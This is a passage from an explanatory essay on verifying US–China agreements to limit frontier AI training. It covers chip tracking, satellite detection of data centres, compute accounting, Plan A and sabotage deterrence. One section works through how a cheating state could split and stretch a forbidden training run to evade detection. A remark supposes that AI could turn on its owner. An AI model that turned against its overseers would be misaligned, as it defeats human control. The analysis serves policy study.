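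But such a channel deals with accidents after they have begun. It could stop a runaway agent from causing a war between the two countries, but it wouldn't make either country's developers more careful before releasing an agent. Harjani expects the channel to change little "in terms of actually dialling back competition", because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

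## Could each side check that the other keeps a limit?

Premise 5 is that the United States and China could neither agree to slow down nor enforce such an agreement. Whether they could enforce an agreement depends on what it limits. Inspectors with access could already confirm that a known data centre was switched off, but they could not yet prove what a running one was computing. Hidden data centres will become harder to find as developers learn to train models with fewer chips.

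### Which agreements need checking

Some promises need little verification. If Washington promises to warn Beijing about runaway AI agents and then stays silent, Beijing is not much worse off than before. A statement of shared principles is also fairly safe to sign with a rival that may ignore it. A limit on training needs more verification, because a country that keeps it while its rival cheats could fall behind.

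Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rated how well countries could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
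| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The rating for weapons is discouraging for the Shenzhen agreement on military AI, but the row on data centres is the important one for premise 5. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can easily split training runs among small sites. Those assumptions make their forecast more robust, but the forecast still depends on five years of serious effort. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers were asking the US government to support such work, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) by Amodo, which makes verification hardware and would benefit from that support.

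### Following the chips

Most verification plans start with chips, because frontier training takes tens of thousands of them and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, therefore favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres.

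The tools available in 2026 for checking a limit are export licences, customs data and company records. Epoch AI has used public information alone to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

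Several proposals would put inspectors in chip factories and track each new chip in a registry until it reached a monitored data centre. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer for it.

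A government could also buy smuggled chips, or stockpile chips before signing. New production would be easier to control, but China has its own chip factories and would have to let foreign inspectors into them. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring the supply chain is technically feasible, but they don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part for premise 5.

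### Finding the data centres

Countries can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving factories with similar power needs. Epoch AI has combined such images with permits and company documents to locate sites holding about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so a wider search would find more.

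Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the study covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Electricity records would help, but the host government controls access to them, and cryptocurrency mines also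 draw large, steady loads of power.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a country secretly tries to complete one in 90 days. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40 percent of that.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
2. In that time, one chip does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
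3. The run therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹), or about 32,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they draw about 45 megawatts.

A single site of 45 megawatts is well above the detection limit. The cheat has several ways to shrink it:

| Change to the run | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Algorithms three times as efficient | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 360 days instead of 90 | 8,000 | 11 MW |
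| Five sites instead of one | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| All three changes | 540 | 0.75 MW |

Together, the three changes make each site 60 times smaller, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, one year of progress would shrink a single site as much as all three changes combined.

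Each method has a drawback. A run that lasts a year may produce an outdated model. Separate sites have to exchange large amounts of data, which internet providers might notice. Training over scattered computers is also immature. The largest successful "decentralized" run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But five professional data centres would be much easier to coordinate than thousands of volunteers' machines, and frontier companies are still publishing research on how to do it.

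More efficient algorithms are the biggest problem, because they make the original limit too high. If training a dangerous model used to take 10²⁶ operations and now takes 3.3 × 10²⁵, training it is legal until the two governments lower the limit.

Lower limits are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with bans starting at 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A 90-day run at the top of that range needs about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. A run of the same length at the bottom, where MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban, needs only 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

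### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to learn what the chips are doing. One method is to account for the chips' time. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days, and the forbidden run needs 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm that permitted work used 90 percent of the time, the remaining 0.9 million chip-days are too few for the run. But four such data centres would together have 3.6 million unexplained chip-days, which is enough, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across a whole country.

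To confirm a declared training run, inspectors could repeat part of it and compare the results. They would need a computing cluster that both countries trusted not to leak the code or the model. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list building such clusters among the tasks still to be done. They also want tests to detect code and data that a cheat has designed to pass a partial repeat.

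Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technical monitoring, which use security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Some chips already have relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around all three kinds until much more research is done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network tap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, but a laboratory test of one chip model doesn't show that the method would work in a data centre whose owner is trying to fool the sensors.

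A simpler safeguard might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not need to read any code. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this safeguard.

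Site inspections need no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, although the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible. Inspectors who came twice a year could miss an entire 90-day training run, so they would need cameras or a permanent presence. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could also expose cheating. These methods work best when many people know about the cheating, and they are probably least effective in countries where informers have the most to fear.

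As a last resort, inspectors can check that chips stay switched off. This makes a complete shutdown easier to verify than a limit on training, but it stops the data centres from earning money. Barnett would rather let existing models keep running, as long as they are not catastrophically dangerous.

That condition matters because a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. The weights of the top open models fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If a model could do AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that such monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant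 clusters. An agreement is therefore easier to verify before such a model exists.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed design for an agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China declare their compute and pause training by 2029. Each moves its chips into data centres that the other can audit, and both later resume training under a shared ceiling on capabilities. Companies have to publish their research methods, but not their models' weights.

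Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would stay hidden, enough for nine of the forbidden runs at once. Plan A does not depend on preventing every hidden run, because the team calculates that a project with so little compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain.

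In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

The critical essay *AI 2040* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. This gap is serious because inspectors can establish what a data centre did but not whether it was too dangerous. Kokotajlo's side replies that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the status quo. The essay also warns that governments able to inspect all AI use could spy on almost everything people do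 with it.

Plan A would deter cheating by putting new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them. Each country would destroy its own computers rather than let them be seized. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that data centres this exposed would tempt governments to strike first or to destroy them in a false alarm.

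### Contain and verify

The "contain and verify" proposal starts from what happens after one country wins the race. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, the United States would be in danger despite having a better AI. It would therefore need to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities, and China would want the same of the United States. Each would also need proof that the other had stopped pursuing those capabilities.

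Containment conflicts with verification. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), finds that export controls can delay a technology's spread but may not contain it permanently. Lasting containment would need China's cooperation, and China has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors who want to keep it behind. If the containment is mutual, the United States also has to give up the capabilities it was racing to get.

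### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) relies on threats more than trust. A country that saw its rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, at first by cyberattack and, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would make such a bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

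This strategy still requires verification, because a state can't sabotage a data centre it hasn't found. It also needs a clear sign that a rival's AI project has become a bid for dominance. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had reached that point. The critical essay on Plan A makes this argument about the plan's threat to destroy compute, and it applies at least as strongly here. Barnett adds that leaders might be unwilling to use force, although he thinks those frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably use it.

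Threats of sabotage could also make an agreement harder to reach, because a declaration of where a country keeps its chips would help inspectors but also show a rival what to attack.

### The arms control analogy

American and Soviet negotiators began by limiting weapons that were large, countable and slow to build. From 1972, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added inspectors on the ground, and the START treaty of 1991 extended the inspections and exchanges of data. Harack and colleagues say new methods of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty possible. Barnett cites START as evidence that countries can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

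Large data centres resemble missile silos in some ways, but small ones are more like biological laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after signing it. In nuclear arms control, a few hidden missiles hardly mattered because each side had thousands, whereas one hidden training run could matter a great deal if it produced an AI that could improve itself. But Kokotajlo points out that AI is much more likely than a nuclear arsenal to turn on its owner, which gives each country its own reason to keep a limit.

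The Soviet Union also negotiated from rough parity. China is behind in both nuclear weapons and AI, which is why Kimmel looked to its nuclear build-up for a parallel. In 2020 China refused to join American and Russian arms talks, saying its arsenal was much smaller. A country with few weapons also loses more by revealing where they are. China has about a tenth of the world's new AI compute, so it could reason the same way about data centres.

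Plan A predicts the opposite, that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Both predictions could be right, because they concern different deals. China would probably reject a cap that preserved the American lead, but might accept a ceiling that applied equally to both countries and gave it time to catch up. Under that second deal, the United States would give up the lead that the "but China" argument is meant to protect.

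Even a well-verified treaty may not last. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. Plan A expects an AI agreement to be fragile too, so it calls for the two countries to use the time it provides to make AI safe within a decade or two.
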